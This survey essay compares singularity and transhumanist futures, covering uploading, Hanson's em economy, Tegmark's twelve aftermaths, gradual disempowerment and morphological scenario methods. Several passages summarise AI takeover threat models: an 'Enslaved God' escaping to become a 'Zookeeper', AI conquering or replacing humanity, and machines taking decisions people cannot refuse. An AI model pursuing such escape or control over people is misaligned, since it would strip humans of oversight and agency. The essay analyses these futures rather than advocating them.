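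An implant that stimulated the brain could also help meet Bostrom's threshold for near-total control over what people sense. Cochlear implants already let deaf people understand speech with about two dozen electrodes, though music often sounds poor. Virtual-reality headsets might control sight and hearing well enough without an operation, but touch, smell and balance are harder to control. The threshold requires most people to have this control most of the time, so billions of people would have to want the technology, and engineers would have to be able to build it.

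### Uploading

Uploading could cross several thresholds at once. In Bostrom's account, it has three steps:

1. Scan: preserve a brain in a glass-like state, slice it and photograph the slices with an array of microscopes.
2. Reconstruct: use image-processing software to trace the network of neurons, and combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves.
3. Emulate: run the whole network on a powerful computer.

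If mind uploading worked, it would produce a mind with the original person's memories and personality, living in a robot body or in virtual reality. The scan would destroy the original brain.

Better scans and more computing power can partly make up for a limited understanding of the brain. Researchers who did not know which details of a neuron mattered could record and simulate them all, but this would take extremely detailed scans and enormous computing power. If they knew that a simple rule captured everything important, they could use a coarser scan and a smaller computer. Bostrom thinks that with good enough machines, uploading might need only slightly more understanding of the brain than scientists had when he wrote.

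Scanning and reconstruction have advanced furthest. In 1986, biologists published a map of a tiny worm's 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections.

The largest complete brain map grew about 460-fold between the worm and the fly, doubling every 4.3 years on average. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so if that pace continued, a complete human map would arrive in about 2107. Two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, and the date depends heavily on whether scanning gets cheaper. Researchers at Harvard and Google needed 1,400 terabytes to store images of one cubic millimetre of human brain. At the same resolution,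 a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

Emulation is further behind. Using the fly map, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. It correctly predicted many responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming, which suggests that the wiring alone reveals a good deal. But the model did not learn or reproduce the fly's full behaviour. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring for four decades, but they still cannot fully reproduce its behaviour.

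A map of the brain's wiring leaves out much of what researchers would need to emulate a brain, such as the strength of many connections and how chemicals in the brain change them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recording brain activity as a separate field alongside mapping and computational modelling. Bostrom's three steps do not include such recordings. The MICrONS team recorded activity in a living mouse before slicing its brain, so that other researchers could compare the wiring with what the neurons did. Uploading a particular person might require similar recordings, or enough knowledge of neurons in general to work out the activity of that person's neurons from the scan.

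### Human generations and software copies

The first upload would be extremely hard to make, but Bostrom estimates that copying it might take minutes or hours, and each copy would begin with all the knowledge and skills of the original. If the number of uploads doubled every hour, one would become a trillion in 40 hours. Today's human population, growing at 1% a year, would take nearly 500 years to reach a trillion. The 40-hour figure assumes that computers able to run a trillion minds already exist, so in practice the number of uploads would grow only as fast as people or machines could build hardware.

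Uploads could also run faster than biological brains, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster in Bostrom's view, and backup copies would protect them from accidents. Their population, lifespan and control over their senses could therefore all reach posthuman levels soon after uploading worked.

The results of biological changes can take years to appear. Parents who choose an embryo in 2026 will not know how the child turned out as an adult until the 2040s. Gene therapies and implants can help adults sooner, but doctors still have to watch for late side effects.

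The less a treatment slows ageing, the longer or larger the trial needed to detect its effect. About 7% of Americans who reach 65 die before 70. By a standard statistical calculation, a five-year trial of 65-year-olds would need roughly 1,200 people to have a good chance of detecting a drug that halved the death rate, and about 40,000 for a drug that reduced it by 10%.

AI might speed up biology a great deal. If AI systems found much more effective treatments, trials could be smaller and more likely to succeed. Researchers also would not have to wait 500 years for evidence of a 500-year life expectancy. If treated 65-year-olds died at a rate of only 0.2% a year for a decade, with no sign of the rate rising, that would already be remarkable evidence. AI could also design more accurate gene edits, and software that decodes brain signals already relies on AI.

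Clinical testing would still limit how much AI could speed up drug development. Suppose a new drug takes five years to discover and prepare and another seven to test in people. If AI made the first stage instant, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so choosing better candidates could save more time than finding them faster. But AI systems would need data from people to identify those better candidates.

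Covid-19 vaccines went from a genetic sequence to approval for emergency use in less than a year, which shows how far money and urgency can speed up development. However, those trials could produce results quickly because enough participants caught the disease within months. A treatment for ageing might cause a new kind of illness after 50 years, which a five-year trial could not rule out.

AI may therefore help uploading more than it helps the biological routes. Tracing neurons through millions of images is a computing task, and researchers could test a fly emulation against a real fly within hours. Moving from flies to mice and then to people would still take many experiments on living brains. But once an emulation ran, its developers could correct and restart it without waiting for anyone to grow up or age.

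## How do the two futures differ, and what could follow each?

A singularity can also be a transhumanist future. Eden found that writers use "singularity" for two very different scenarios. In one, superintelligent machines appear within about four decades and, unless people take precautions, become one of the greatest threats to human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology over a similar period, become superintelligent, and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden quotes the philosopher David Pearce's question, "Will our successors be our descendants?" He calls the two scenarios AI and IA, for "intelligence amplification", and regards them as competing in a race.

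Eden notes that accounts of the AI scenario are often dystopian and those of the IA scenario usually utopian, but his argument gives little support to this contrast. He expects the danger to come from indifference, like that of people who build a motorway with hardly a thought for the anthill in its path. The wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent a superior mind may be. Eden applies this to posthuman minds as well as artificial ones, so unenhanced people might have as much to fear from enhanced people as from machines.

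Bostrom instead distinguishes the scenarios by pace, as a steep and a gradual route to a posthuman condition. The two distinctions address separate questions, which minds become superhuman and how quickly. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be a fast change in machines, while embryo selection would be a slow change in people. Kurzweil's forecast falls between these examples. Bostrom describes it as a steady acceleration across many technologies, more gradual than a near-overnight transformation by self-improving AI, and Kurzweil expects people to take part by merging with the machines.

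### The typical cases compared

The table compares the usual version of each future, a fast rise in machine intelligence and a slower change in people.

| | Singularity | Transhumanist future |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes more intelligent | Machines, and perhaps people later | People, or their children |
| Pace | Months to a few decades | Decades to centuries, though uploading could be faster |
| Who decides | A few companies and governments, and later perhaps the machines | Patients, parents, doctors and regulators, in millions of separate decisions |
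| Can individuals decline? | They can avoid using the machines, but not the changes the machines cause | Adults can, possibly at a cost, but children cannot choose their genes |
| Reversibility | Low once people depend on the machines or cannot overrule them | Mixed: patients can stop taking a drug, but children inherit edited genes |
| Early signs | AI research keeps accelerating without a matching increase in chips or staff | Death rates stop rising with age in treated people, or healthy people start buying implants |

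Declining enhancement is less simple than the table suggests. In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the journalist Joel Garreau imagined humanity dividing into the Enhanced, who adopt the new technologies, the Naturals, who could have them but refuse, and the Rest, who cannot get them. Only the Naturals have declined, and their choice would put them at a disadvantage if enhancement worked well. A surgeon who refused a drug that steadied her colleagues' hands would be as good at her job as before, but patients might start choosing her colleagues instead.

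Refusing AI could become harder in a similar way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people might need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Someone could still live without AI, as some people live without electricity, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that governed the whole planet.

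Bostrom thinks the yearly chance of a posthuman civilisation returning to the human condition might fall once superintelligence and self-sufficient space colonies made civilisation more secure. That security could also make it harder to undo a change that people had come to regret.

### Both, either or neither

An online list, *60+ Possible Futures*, sorts scenarios by whether anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a human mind), whether humanity survives, and whether people change greatly. It includes an example of each combination.

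| | People stay much as they are | People change radically |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody builds AGI** | Stagnation: humanity lives sustainably, stops innovating and eventually forgets the idea of AGI | Pivotal Act by Cyborgs: people with enhanced intelligence find a way to stop anyone from ever building AGI |
| **Someone builds AGI** | Human Retirement: AGI does all the work, and people share the products and live in leisure | Multipolar Cohabitation: humans, robots, cyborgs and uploads trade with one another, and none is stronger than all the rest combined |

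Even a future with neither a singularity nor a transhumanist transformation could bring progress. If AI remained a useful tool and life expectancy rose to 100, the world would still belong in the top left cell of the table.

A transhumanist future without a singularity gets surprisingly little attention. Of the list's 22 futures without AGI, only the cyborg one mentions enhanced people, who use their intelligence to deal with AI. The list has no scenario in which medicine keeps improving until people live for 500 years.

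### Which comes first?

Bostrom points out that even if his Technological Completion Conjecture is true, the results may depend on the order in which people develop technologies, as well as on laws, individual choices and chance. The order of human enhancement and superintelligence matters because whichever comes first could change who makes decisions about the other.

If enhancement came first, more intelligent people would design the machines. They might find a flaw that nobody alive today would notice in a plan for controlling superintelligence. They would probably also build superintelligence sooner, because building it and controlling it require much the same abilities. Enhancement would therefore make a singularity safer only if it improved control more than it shortened the time available, or if enhanced people were better at recognising when to stop. The cyborgs in *60+ Possible Futures*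 do stop, but a small group able to impose a permanent ban on the whole world would itself be dangerous.

Enhancement may also be too slow to come first, since selected embryos take decades to become researchers and AI agents already do part of the research at leading companies. It could come first only if it worked on adults, as implants and drugs do, or if governments delayed AI for decades.

If superintelligence came first, human enhancement might follow quickly, though new treatments would still need testing. People's reasons for choosing it would change. A memory implant might no longer help someone get a job, since machines would do the work better, but people might want one for pleasure or to understand what the machines were doing. They might also have less freedom to choose. One commenter on the list expects a superintelligence whose plans require reshaping any humans who want to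 take part in the technological world.

A serious mistake would also probably be easier to recover from if enhancement came before superintelligence. A hostile superintelligence could kill everyone before enhancement had begun, while a failed enhancement programme could harm many people but would probably leave others able to learn from the failure.

The two futures may develop together. Another commenter describes an "Accelerated Symbiosis" in which AI and human enhancement advance in parallel, with regulatory struggles, setbacks and close calls. In this scenario, people end up enhanced to different degrees, and some are left behind. This seems more realistic than one development following the other, at least for the coming decades, since researchers already use AI to decode brain signals.

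### Would people and machines merge?

Kurzweil expects the question of which comes first to become meaningless because people and machines will merge. In the "Neuralink AI" scenario in *60+ Possible Futures*, people become the AGI instead of building a separate one, using brain implants that add increasingly cheap computing power.

An obvious objection is that the biological part would soon contribute very little. Suppose an implant starts with 1% of the brain's capacity and doubles every year. It would overtake the brain during the seventh year and have about 10,000 times the brain's capacity after 20 years. Kurzweil accepts that the machine part would come to dominate but still considers the result human.

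He doesn't say in his answer why anyone would keep the biological part. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), the interviewer asked whether people and machines might complement each other's strengths. Hanson replied that both might always have jobs if there were only a few of each, but that once people can make more machines than they need, machines may become better at most jobs, as cars are now better than horses at most transport. He thought people would keep more jobs if the machines were very different from people.

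A merged mind would face the same competition from machines with no biological part. If its machine part thought a thousand times faster than the brain, then each second it waited for the brain to consider a question would be long enough for it to do nearly 17 minutes of thinking at the brain's speed. In chess, a strong player working with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but the programs improved until human corrections mostly made their play worse.

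A small part of a mind could still choose the whole mind's goals, just as a company's directors control it while doing little of its work. But the machine part would have to obey, and the person would have to understand its proposals well enough to reject bad ones. Someone who approved a thousand recommendations a day without understanding them would be in control only formally. People who merged with AI would therefore still face the problem of controlling it, each within their own mind.

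### Garreau's Heaven, Hell and Prevail

In his book, Garreau considers how genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology could together affect humanity. In his Heaven scenario, disease and wealth inequality disappear, and developments that recently sounded like science fiction keep arriving earlier than expected. In his Hell scenario, the same technologies spread until an accident or a malicious act brings humanity close to extinction.

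In both the Heaven and Hell scenarios, technology keeps accelerating and society does little to change its course. They differ in whether cures and wealth spread faster than weapons, as in Heaven, or more slowly, as in Hell.

Garreau's third scenario, Prevail, draws on the ideas of the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In Prevail, unlike in Heaven and Hell, the pace of technology does not determine the outcome, because people find new ways to cooperate about as fast as new problems appear. This fits much of history better than Heaven or Hell does. However, Prevail describes an ability to cope more than a particular world, so almost any future that people survived with some difficulty could count as an example.

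### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

The physicist Max Tegmark described a larger set of twelve outcomes in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them. The table groups them by who holds final power and whether humans survive.

| Who holds power | Do humans survive? | Scenarios | What produces the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence | Yes | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God, Gatekeeper, Zookeeper | Nobody can overrule the AI, and its goals leave room for people |
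| AI | No | Conquerors, Descendants | AI has no use for people, or people accept it as their heir |
| Humans | Yes | Enslaved God, 1984, Reversion | People confine a superintelligence or stop everyone from building one |
| Several kinds of mind | Yes | Libertarian Utopia, Egalitarian Utopia | Everyone respects the rules on property and income |
| Nobody | No | Self-destruction | Nuclear war, a biological disaster or something similar comes first |

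Machines hold final power in half of the scenarios, but their power alone does not determine how people live. The Benevolent Dictator and the Zookeeper are equally powerful AIs, and the only important difference between them is their goals. The Benevolent Dictator enforces strict rules, and most people approve, while the people kept by the Zookeeper feel like zoo animals.

When people hold power, the outcome depends on who they are. In the Enslaved God scenario, the people who control the AI could use its inventions for good or ill. In the 1984 scenario, a surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research, while in Reversion humanity returns to living much like the Amish. Both require permanent worldwide enforcement, which Bostrom thought would be very hard to achieve.

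The Libertarian Utopia relies on property rights. Someone who owned a little land could rent it to machines and live comfortably on the income. But much more intelligent neighbours could take the land by force or trick the owner into signing it away, so the arrangement would last only while they chose to respect it or could restrain one another.

Cyborgs appear in only three of the twelve scenarios: the two utopias and Gatekeeper. In Gatekeeper, an AI prevents the creation of another superintelligence and so stops technological progress. None of the twelve outcomes depends on human enhancement.

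### Hanson's economy of uploads

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) examines one future in far more detail. Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", become cheap while other forms of AI are still less than halfway to human ability. He then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out how ems would live, usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation.

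An employer could copy a trained em as often as it liked. Hanson therefore estimates that once about a thousand people have been scanned and their ems compete for jobs, nearly all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of running an em. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people. Many workers would be "spurs", copies made for a short task and then retired or deleted.

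Ems would be poor, but they would not have to suffer hunger, illness or physical pain. They would work most of the time and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Hanson expects most of them to be glad to exist, partly because employers would copy people who enjoyed working.

The economy could double every few weeks if workers could be copied. Today, factories can produce more machines but not more people to operate them. If they could produce both, the economy could grow about as fast as factories could reproduce themselves. Hanson gets a similar figure from his earlier work on growth modes. An economist objected on Econlib (2016) that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson does not have. The objection is fair if the claim is a forecast. Within the scenario, fast growth follows fairly naturally from copyable workers, although mines, power stations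 and cooling systems would have to expand at the same pace.

Humans could not earn wages in this world and would have to live on investments. Hanson expects their total wealth to rise quickly while their share of all wealth falls. For example, if the economy doubled every month and human wealth every two months, after a year people would be 64 times richer but their share would be one sixty-fourth of its original size.

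Hanson compares these people to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill. But today's retirees vote, and many are the workers' parents. Hanson also expects the em era to last only a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to an em running at the typical speed. He says he doesn't know what would come next. Even if the comparison holds for that period, it is little reassurance to someone hoping for 40 years of retirement.

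Hanson's assumption about which technology would come first is weaker now that AI agents can do substantial research tasks while researchers still cannot fully emulate a tiny worm. His view has also broadened. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later essay in which he expects AI to cause the next economic transition, perhaps as emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms". Yet he was still presenting the em scenario a decade after the book, in a talk titled *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026).

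Wages would still tend to fall towards the cost of hardware with any AI that people could copy cheaply, wherever it could replace workers. By Hanson's reasoning, an AI that did not resemble a human might leave people more jobs. But it would also be less likely to share human habits such as respect for old people and their savings.

If emulation arrives, how much warning people get will depend on which of three technologies is ready last. Hanson expects a broad, widely anticipated transition if cheap computers come last. If scanning comes last, the transition would be narrower, but people should still see it coming. If models of brain cells come last, it would be narrow and unexpected. Cell models seem to lag behind scanning today, so the case with the least warning deserves attention.

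### Gradual disempowerment

In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose control without a sudden leap in AI or a plot by machines. The key assumption is that institutions serve people largely because they need human work and thought. If AI supplied both, institutions would no longer have that reason to serve people.

The economy is the clearest example. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and, with it, their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster competitors without it. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take,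 which would speed up the shift to AI.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and people can refuse to do these things. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies to oil states, which need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Culture also depends on people, since an ideology that destroys its followers disappears with them. If AI systems could also create and spread ideas, such an ideology could survive without its followers.

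Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, as in Hanson's scenario. In the absolute form, they struggle to obtain necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy. Income from the state might not be a lasting solution, because the government would no longer depend on the people it supported. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

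The assumption about institutions is partly right, but oil wealth does not always lead to the same outcome. Norway has been rich in oil for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Many countries also support people who cannot work. These examples suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, though in each case other people still work and pay taxes.

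Unlike most accounts of distant futures, this one comes with measurements that could show whether it is happening. Signs would include a falling share of income going to workers, more major business decisions made mainly by AI, and more spending by AI systems without human supervision. No single sign would be conclusive. Workers' share of income, for example, can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

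### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and little counteracts this. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and to recent writers' strikes over the use of AI. Highly skilled workers may also be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation.

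These examples show that conflict is likely, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues suggest resistance might fail partly because AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so resistance would probably be most effective before machines could replace workers.

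Jedlička also proposes a "social singularity", an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of superintelligence could lead to mass protests or a bitter political conflict even if the technology stalled. Expectations about AI are already part of politics. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development.

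### What the scenarios share and omit

Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 ways in which humans and AI might coexist and finds that most involve people giving up control. This does not make loss of control more probable, since the result partly reflects the selection of futures. But the result also follows from an assumption in many of the scenarios that machines eventually do nearly all work better than people. People's position must then depend on something other than their usefulness, such as property rights, the machines' goals, or a government able to enforce a ban.

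The scenarios rarely explain how the world would reach the futures they describe, or why different countries would reach the same one. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. One region might share the gains while another leaves displaced workers with nothing. People might then move between regions or demand the same treatment at home.

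Tegmark's aftermaths, as Conn summarises them, also have no durations, whereas Hanson gives his em era a year or two. Several of these aftermaths could be stages in a longer history. An Enslaved God could escape and become a Zookeeper, or a Libertarian Utopia could end when the strongest minds stopped respecting property.

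## How is a set of long-run scenarios built?

Garreau, Tegmark and Hanson each started from their own ideas about what might happen. A set of scenarios built that way can miss possibilities its author never thought of. Morphological analysis is more systematic. Researchers list the possible values of several factors, form every combination, and remove the ones that contradict themselves.

One detailed example comes from the search for extraterrestrial civilisations. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes ten scenarios for what Earth's technology might be like in 1,000 years, to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. It uses Earth because no other technology is known. The paper presents all ten scenarios as plausible and does not rank them by probability.

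### Combining the factors

The authors began with three factors that describe society worldwide:

- economy: scarcity, or non-scarcity, in which most resources are effectively unlimited
- politics: rule by one, by a few, by all or by none
- society: hierarchical or distributed

These give 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The values are deliberately abstract because today's ideologies may mean nothing in a thousand years. On this scheme, the present world has scarcity, rule by a few and a hierarchical society.

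Five more factors describe the technosphere, which is all of a civilisation's technology. One compares the technosphere with the biosphere, which includes all living things.

| Factor | Possible values | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the biosphere | Identical; technology contains all life; life contains all technology; partial overlap; no overlap | Partial overlap |
| Main centres in space | One; two; several; none | One |
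| Development | Evolved through competition; designed | Evolved |
| Highest order of technology | Links people to nature; links people to other technology; links technologies to one another without people | Links people to other technology |
| Smallest scale of connected systems | Below a nanometre; a nanometre to a micrometre; above a micrometre | A nanometre to a micrometre |

There are 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 technological combinations. Pairing each with each of the 16 kinds of society gives 5,760 possible worlds.

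### Removing the contradictions

Because 5,760 worlds are too many to examine one at a time, the values were compared in pairs. The social factors produce 20 pairs and the technological ones 113. Each pair received a score from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). For example, rule by one is inconsistent with a distributed society, so every combination that contained both could be discarded.

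A pair of social values had to score at least 2, and 12 of the 20 did. Only three complete combinations were free of rejected pairs:

- scarcity, rule by one and a hierarchical society
- scarcity, rule by a few and a hierarchical society
- non-scarcity, rule by all and a distributed society

The technological pairs had to score 3, and 63 of the 113 did. Each technological combination contains ten pairs and was rejected if any of them scored lower. Rejecting 44% of the pairs therefore removed 97% of the combinations, leaving 11 of the 360.

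The authors wanted a shorter list, which probably explains the stricter rule for technology. But under that rule, moderately consistent pairs that passed in the other list failed in the technological one. Some of the rejected technological futures may therefore be unlikely rather than contradictory.

Combining three kinds of society with 11 kinds of technology gives 33 possible worlds. To choose among these, the authors borrowed from causal layered analysis, a method that looks beneath events and institutions for the worldviews and myths that support them. They gave each kind of society and technology a myth. The myth for a society with scarcity and rule by a few, for instance, was "survival of the fittest". They then decided whether each pair of myths could belong to the same civilisation, which left 16 worlds. They had already grouped similar technologies into six clusters, so they merged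 the worlds that shared both a society and a cluster, leaving ten scenarios.

| Scenario | Economy and rule | Technology | What the world is like | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Big Brother is Watching | Scarcity, one | Like today's | An autocrat rations resources on a closely monitored Earth | 30 billion |
| S2 Wild West | Scarcity, few | Like today's | Competition for resources intensifies, and the Moon and Mars have cities | 100 billion |
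| S3 Golden Age | Non-scarcity, all | Like today's | Everyone has enough, and power is decentralised | 10 billion |
| S4 Living with the Land | Scarcity, few | Mostly lost | People live by subsistence, with simple tools | 400 million |
| S5 Transhumanism | Non-scarcity, all | Planetary engineering | People have redesigned Earth's biosphere and made Mars habitable | 40 billion |
| S6 Sword of Damocles | Scarcity, few | Planetary engineering | Everyone depends on fragile life-support technology | 200 billion |
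| S7 Restoration | Non-scarcity, all | Merged with nature | After a collapse, people use simple technology to repair the damage | 4 billion |
| S8 Ouroboros | Scarcity, few | Merged with nature | Oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe, and growth alternates with collapse | 30 billion |
| S9 Deus Ex Machina | Non-scarcity, all | Moves away from Earth | Sentient AI spreads through the solar system and leaves people gifts | 200 trillion |
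| S10 Out of Eden | Non-scarcity, all | Separate from living things | Opponents of technology keep Earth pristine while its supporters live in space | 30 billion |

"Like today's" means that the technology has the same values on all five factors, though the machines could be very different. The Golden Age, which is unrelated to Vinge's scenario of that name, has small settlements as far as the outer solar system.

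### From factors to worlds

A list of eight values gives little detail about how people live, so the next step was worldbuilding, which means creating a detailed and coherent imaginary world, as novelists and game designers do. For each scenario, the researchers wrote a history leading from the present and chose a population for each planet. They then considered how people would meet nine basic needs, including subsistence, protection, affection and freedom. From those needs they worked out how much land people would use for farms and cities, and what technology an astronomer might see from a distance.

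Starting from needs avoids the common shortcut of assuming that past growth will continue. In 1964, the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed that civilisation's energy use would keep growing by 1% a year, which would bring it level with the Sun's output in 3,200 years. He saw no reason why growth should slow substantially. Of the ten scenarios, only S9 comes close to his rate, and five have stopped growing.

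Anthropic's language model Claude helped with much of the writing. It drafted a first assessment of whether the pairs were consistent, with arguments for and against, and turned combinations of values into prose. It also drafted a description of about 300 to 500 words for each final scenario. When a draft violated one of the scenario's conditions, the authors had Claude rewrite it.

The authors themselves chose the factors, decided the final scores, grouped the technologies, named the myths and judged which myths were compatible. They report that Claude saved them a lot of time but made some mistakes, which they corrected. This seems a sensible division of labour, though a first draft can still influence the people who check it. A second team could test for this influence by scoring the same pairs without seeing Claude's arguments.

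Haqq-Misra and colleagues accept that other teams might build quite different worlds from the same factors, and they see this as a sign of real uncertainty rather than a flaw in the method. The populations and other figures therefore depend on the researchers' judgement as well as on the factors. The figures are still precise enough for others to use, and a follow-up study, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), simulates all ten scenarios.

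### Transhumanism and Deus Ex Machina compared

S5 and S9 are the closest matches in the set to a transhumanist future and a singularity.

| | S5 Transhumanism | S9 Deus Ex Machina |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Non-scarcity | Non-scarcity |
| Politics | Rule by all | Rule by all |
| Society | Distributed | Distributed |
| Relation to the biosphere | Technology contains all life | No overlap |
| Main centres in space | Two, Earth and Mars | None |
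| Development | Designed | Designed |
| Highest order of technology | Links people to other technology | Links technologies to one another without people |
| Smallest scale | A nanometre to a micrometre | The same, or smaller |
| Growth | None | 0.98% a year |

The two societies have identical values, so the scenarios differ only in their technology. In S5, people use technology to remake two planets. In S9, the machines no longer depend on people. They build enormous structures away from Earth and leave its biosphere almost untouched.

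Although S5 is named "Transhumanism", none of its eight factors describes people's bodies, minds or lifespans. Its summary mentions human enhancement only as something enthusiasts explore, and its population of 40 billion is far below Bostrom's threshold of a trillion. S5 might therefore not be a posthuman future, whereas S9 has 200 times the threshold population if its artificial minds count.

S9 need not involve a singularity either. Its growth rate, averaged over a thousand years, is slower than the recent growth of the world economy. The factors describe the world at the end of the period, and the authors simply drew a curve from today's energy use to the final figure. Sentient AI could have emerged within a decade or over several centuries, so the scenario does not specify the speed that defines a singularity.

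The energy figures are also of limited use, because each one is the scenario's population multiplied by 75 gigajoules per person per year, which is enough for a good life today. S9 uses thousands of times as much energy as S5 only because it has about 5,000 times as many inhabitants. An artificial mind might need far more or far less energy than a person.

S6 has the same technology as S5, but under scarcity and rule by a few, so comparing them shows how much the authors think politics and economics matter. S6 has five times as many people, and its population is still growing. Its air contains about 70 times as much carbon dioxide as today's, while the people of S5 have restored their air to its state before agriculture.

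S9 has no oligarchic counterpart in the set. In such a version, the machines would leave, and a few families would seize their gifts and ration them to everyone else. Both halves of that world passed the pairwise tests, but the authors rejected the combination when they compared the myths. Someone who read only the final ten scenarios could easily conclude that machines leaving Earth would bring shared abundance, because only that version remained.

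### What the set leaves out

The comparison of myths removed many more combinations, including five of the six possible autocracies. Rule by one remains only with technology like today's, and technology that operates without people remains only alongside non-scarcity and rule by all. The set therefore doesn't include gradual disempowerment, in which machines take over most work while ordinary people lose power.

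These decisions don't seem to follow a consistent standard. One accepted scenario, S8, combines "survival of the fittest" with "environmental sustainability". In it, oligarchs exploit the Earth and the air contains more than three times as much carbon dioxide as it does today. If those two myths are compatible, a scenario in which an oligarchy hoards the gifts of departing machines should be acceptable too.

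All ten scenarios assume from the start that humans have neither died out nor split into new species, that no other animal on Earth makes technology, and that no extraterrestrial technology has interfered. The scenarios were meant for studying how people and technology shape each other, so it made sense to leave out extinction. But a comparison of the singularity with other futures also needs to include the singularity's worst outcome, human extinction.

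The assumption about species excludes much of what transhumanists discuss. People who edited their genes for centuries, or adapted their bodies to life on Mars, might no longer be able to have children with people on Earth. The set includes a scenario in which machines become humanity's successors (S9), but none in which modified humans do.

The Millennium Project's *Very Long-Range Scenarios* (2012) presents six scenarios for the year 3000. Researchers based them on a panel's answers to a two-round questionnaire sent in 1999 and 2000. In one scenario, humanity disappears by the twenty-fourth century and artificial life forms prepare to leave the solar system. In another, three forms of life coexist: people who reject much advanced technology, people who have merged with it, and artificial beings beyond human control.

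The panel also rated 19 factors for plausibility, importance and how much policy could affect them, and the organisers multiplied the three average scores to rank them. Human genetics came second and immortality second to last, yet in the first scenario people die only by accident or choice. The set is more varied than the newer one, and includes a scenario written as a lecture on the history of time travel, but it had no comparable test of consistency.

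The worldbuilding method has another weakness for this subject. Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat human needs as universal and constant, and they doubt the method would work a million years ahead. But technology could change people's needs long before evolution did. An uploaded mind would need electricity and spare parts instead of food, and people who did not age might think differently about children, risk and retirement.

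The obvious fix is to add a factor for how far people have changed, with values such as "hardly", "enhanced" and "no longer biological". This would triple the number of possible worlds to 17,280 but add only 51 pairs of technological values to score. The method can handle such additions easily if someone thinks of them, but its results are systematic only within the factors and assumptions people choose at the start.

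### Two axes

A much quicker method uses only two uncertain factors. Each becomes an axis of a graph, and the four quarters become four scenarios. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes a well-known set whose axes are how closely the world is aligned and how well it can adapt. For example, "Lock Step" is a closely aligned world that adapts poorly, and "Hack Attack" is a world that is weak in both.

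The futurist Jamais Cascio, in a collection from Imagining the Digital Future (2023), proposed two questions for 2040: whether humans can say no to AI, and whether AI can say no to humans. The four worlds might look like this:

| | AI can refuse people | AI cannot refuse people |
|---|---|---|
| **People can refuse AI** | Each side has to negotiate with the other | AI is a tool that people can put down |
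| **People cannot refuse AI** | Machines decide, and people live with the result | Obedient machines run everything, so whoever commands them has enormous power |

Four scenarios are easy to remember, and readers can see exactly how they differ, but everything else has to fit inside them. Cascio's grid, for example, has no place for lifespans, population or whether people have changed. The axes may also lose their meaning over a long period. It makes sense to ask how closely countries will cooperate in 2040, but the question may not make sense in a world without countries. Cascio's questions should last longer, because they apply as long as both people and AI exist.

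### Nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, also presents its scenarios on two axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer or several lead it. Its five scenarios each have two endings and reach only into the early 2030s. But they are based on a morphological analysis, because the think tank considered two axes too few.

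The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for policy and were as independent as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. Rejecting one pair of answers to two of the questions removes a quarter of these sets, or 128.

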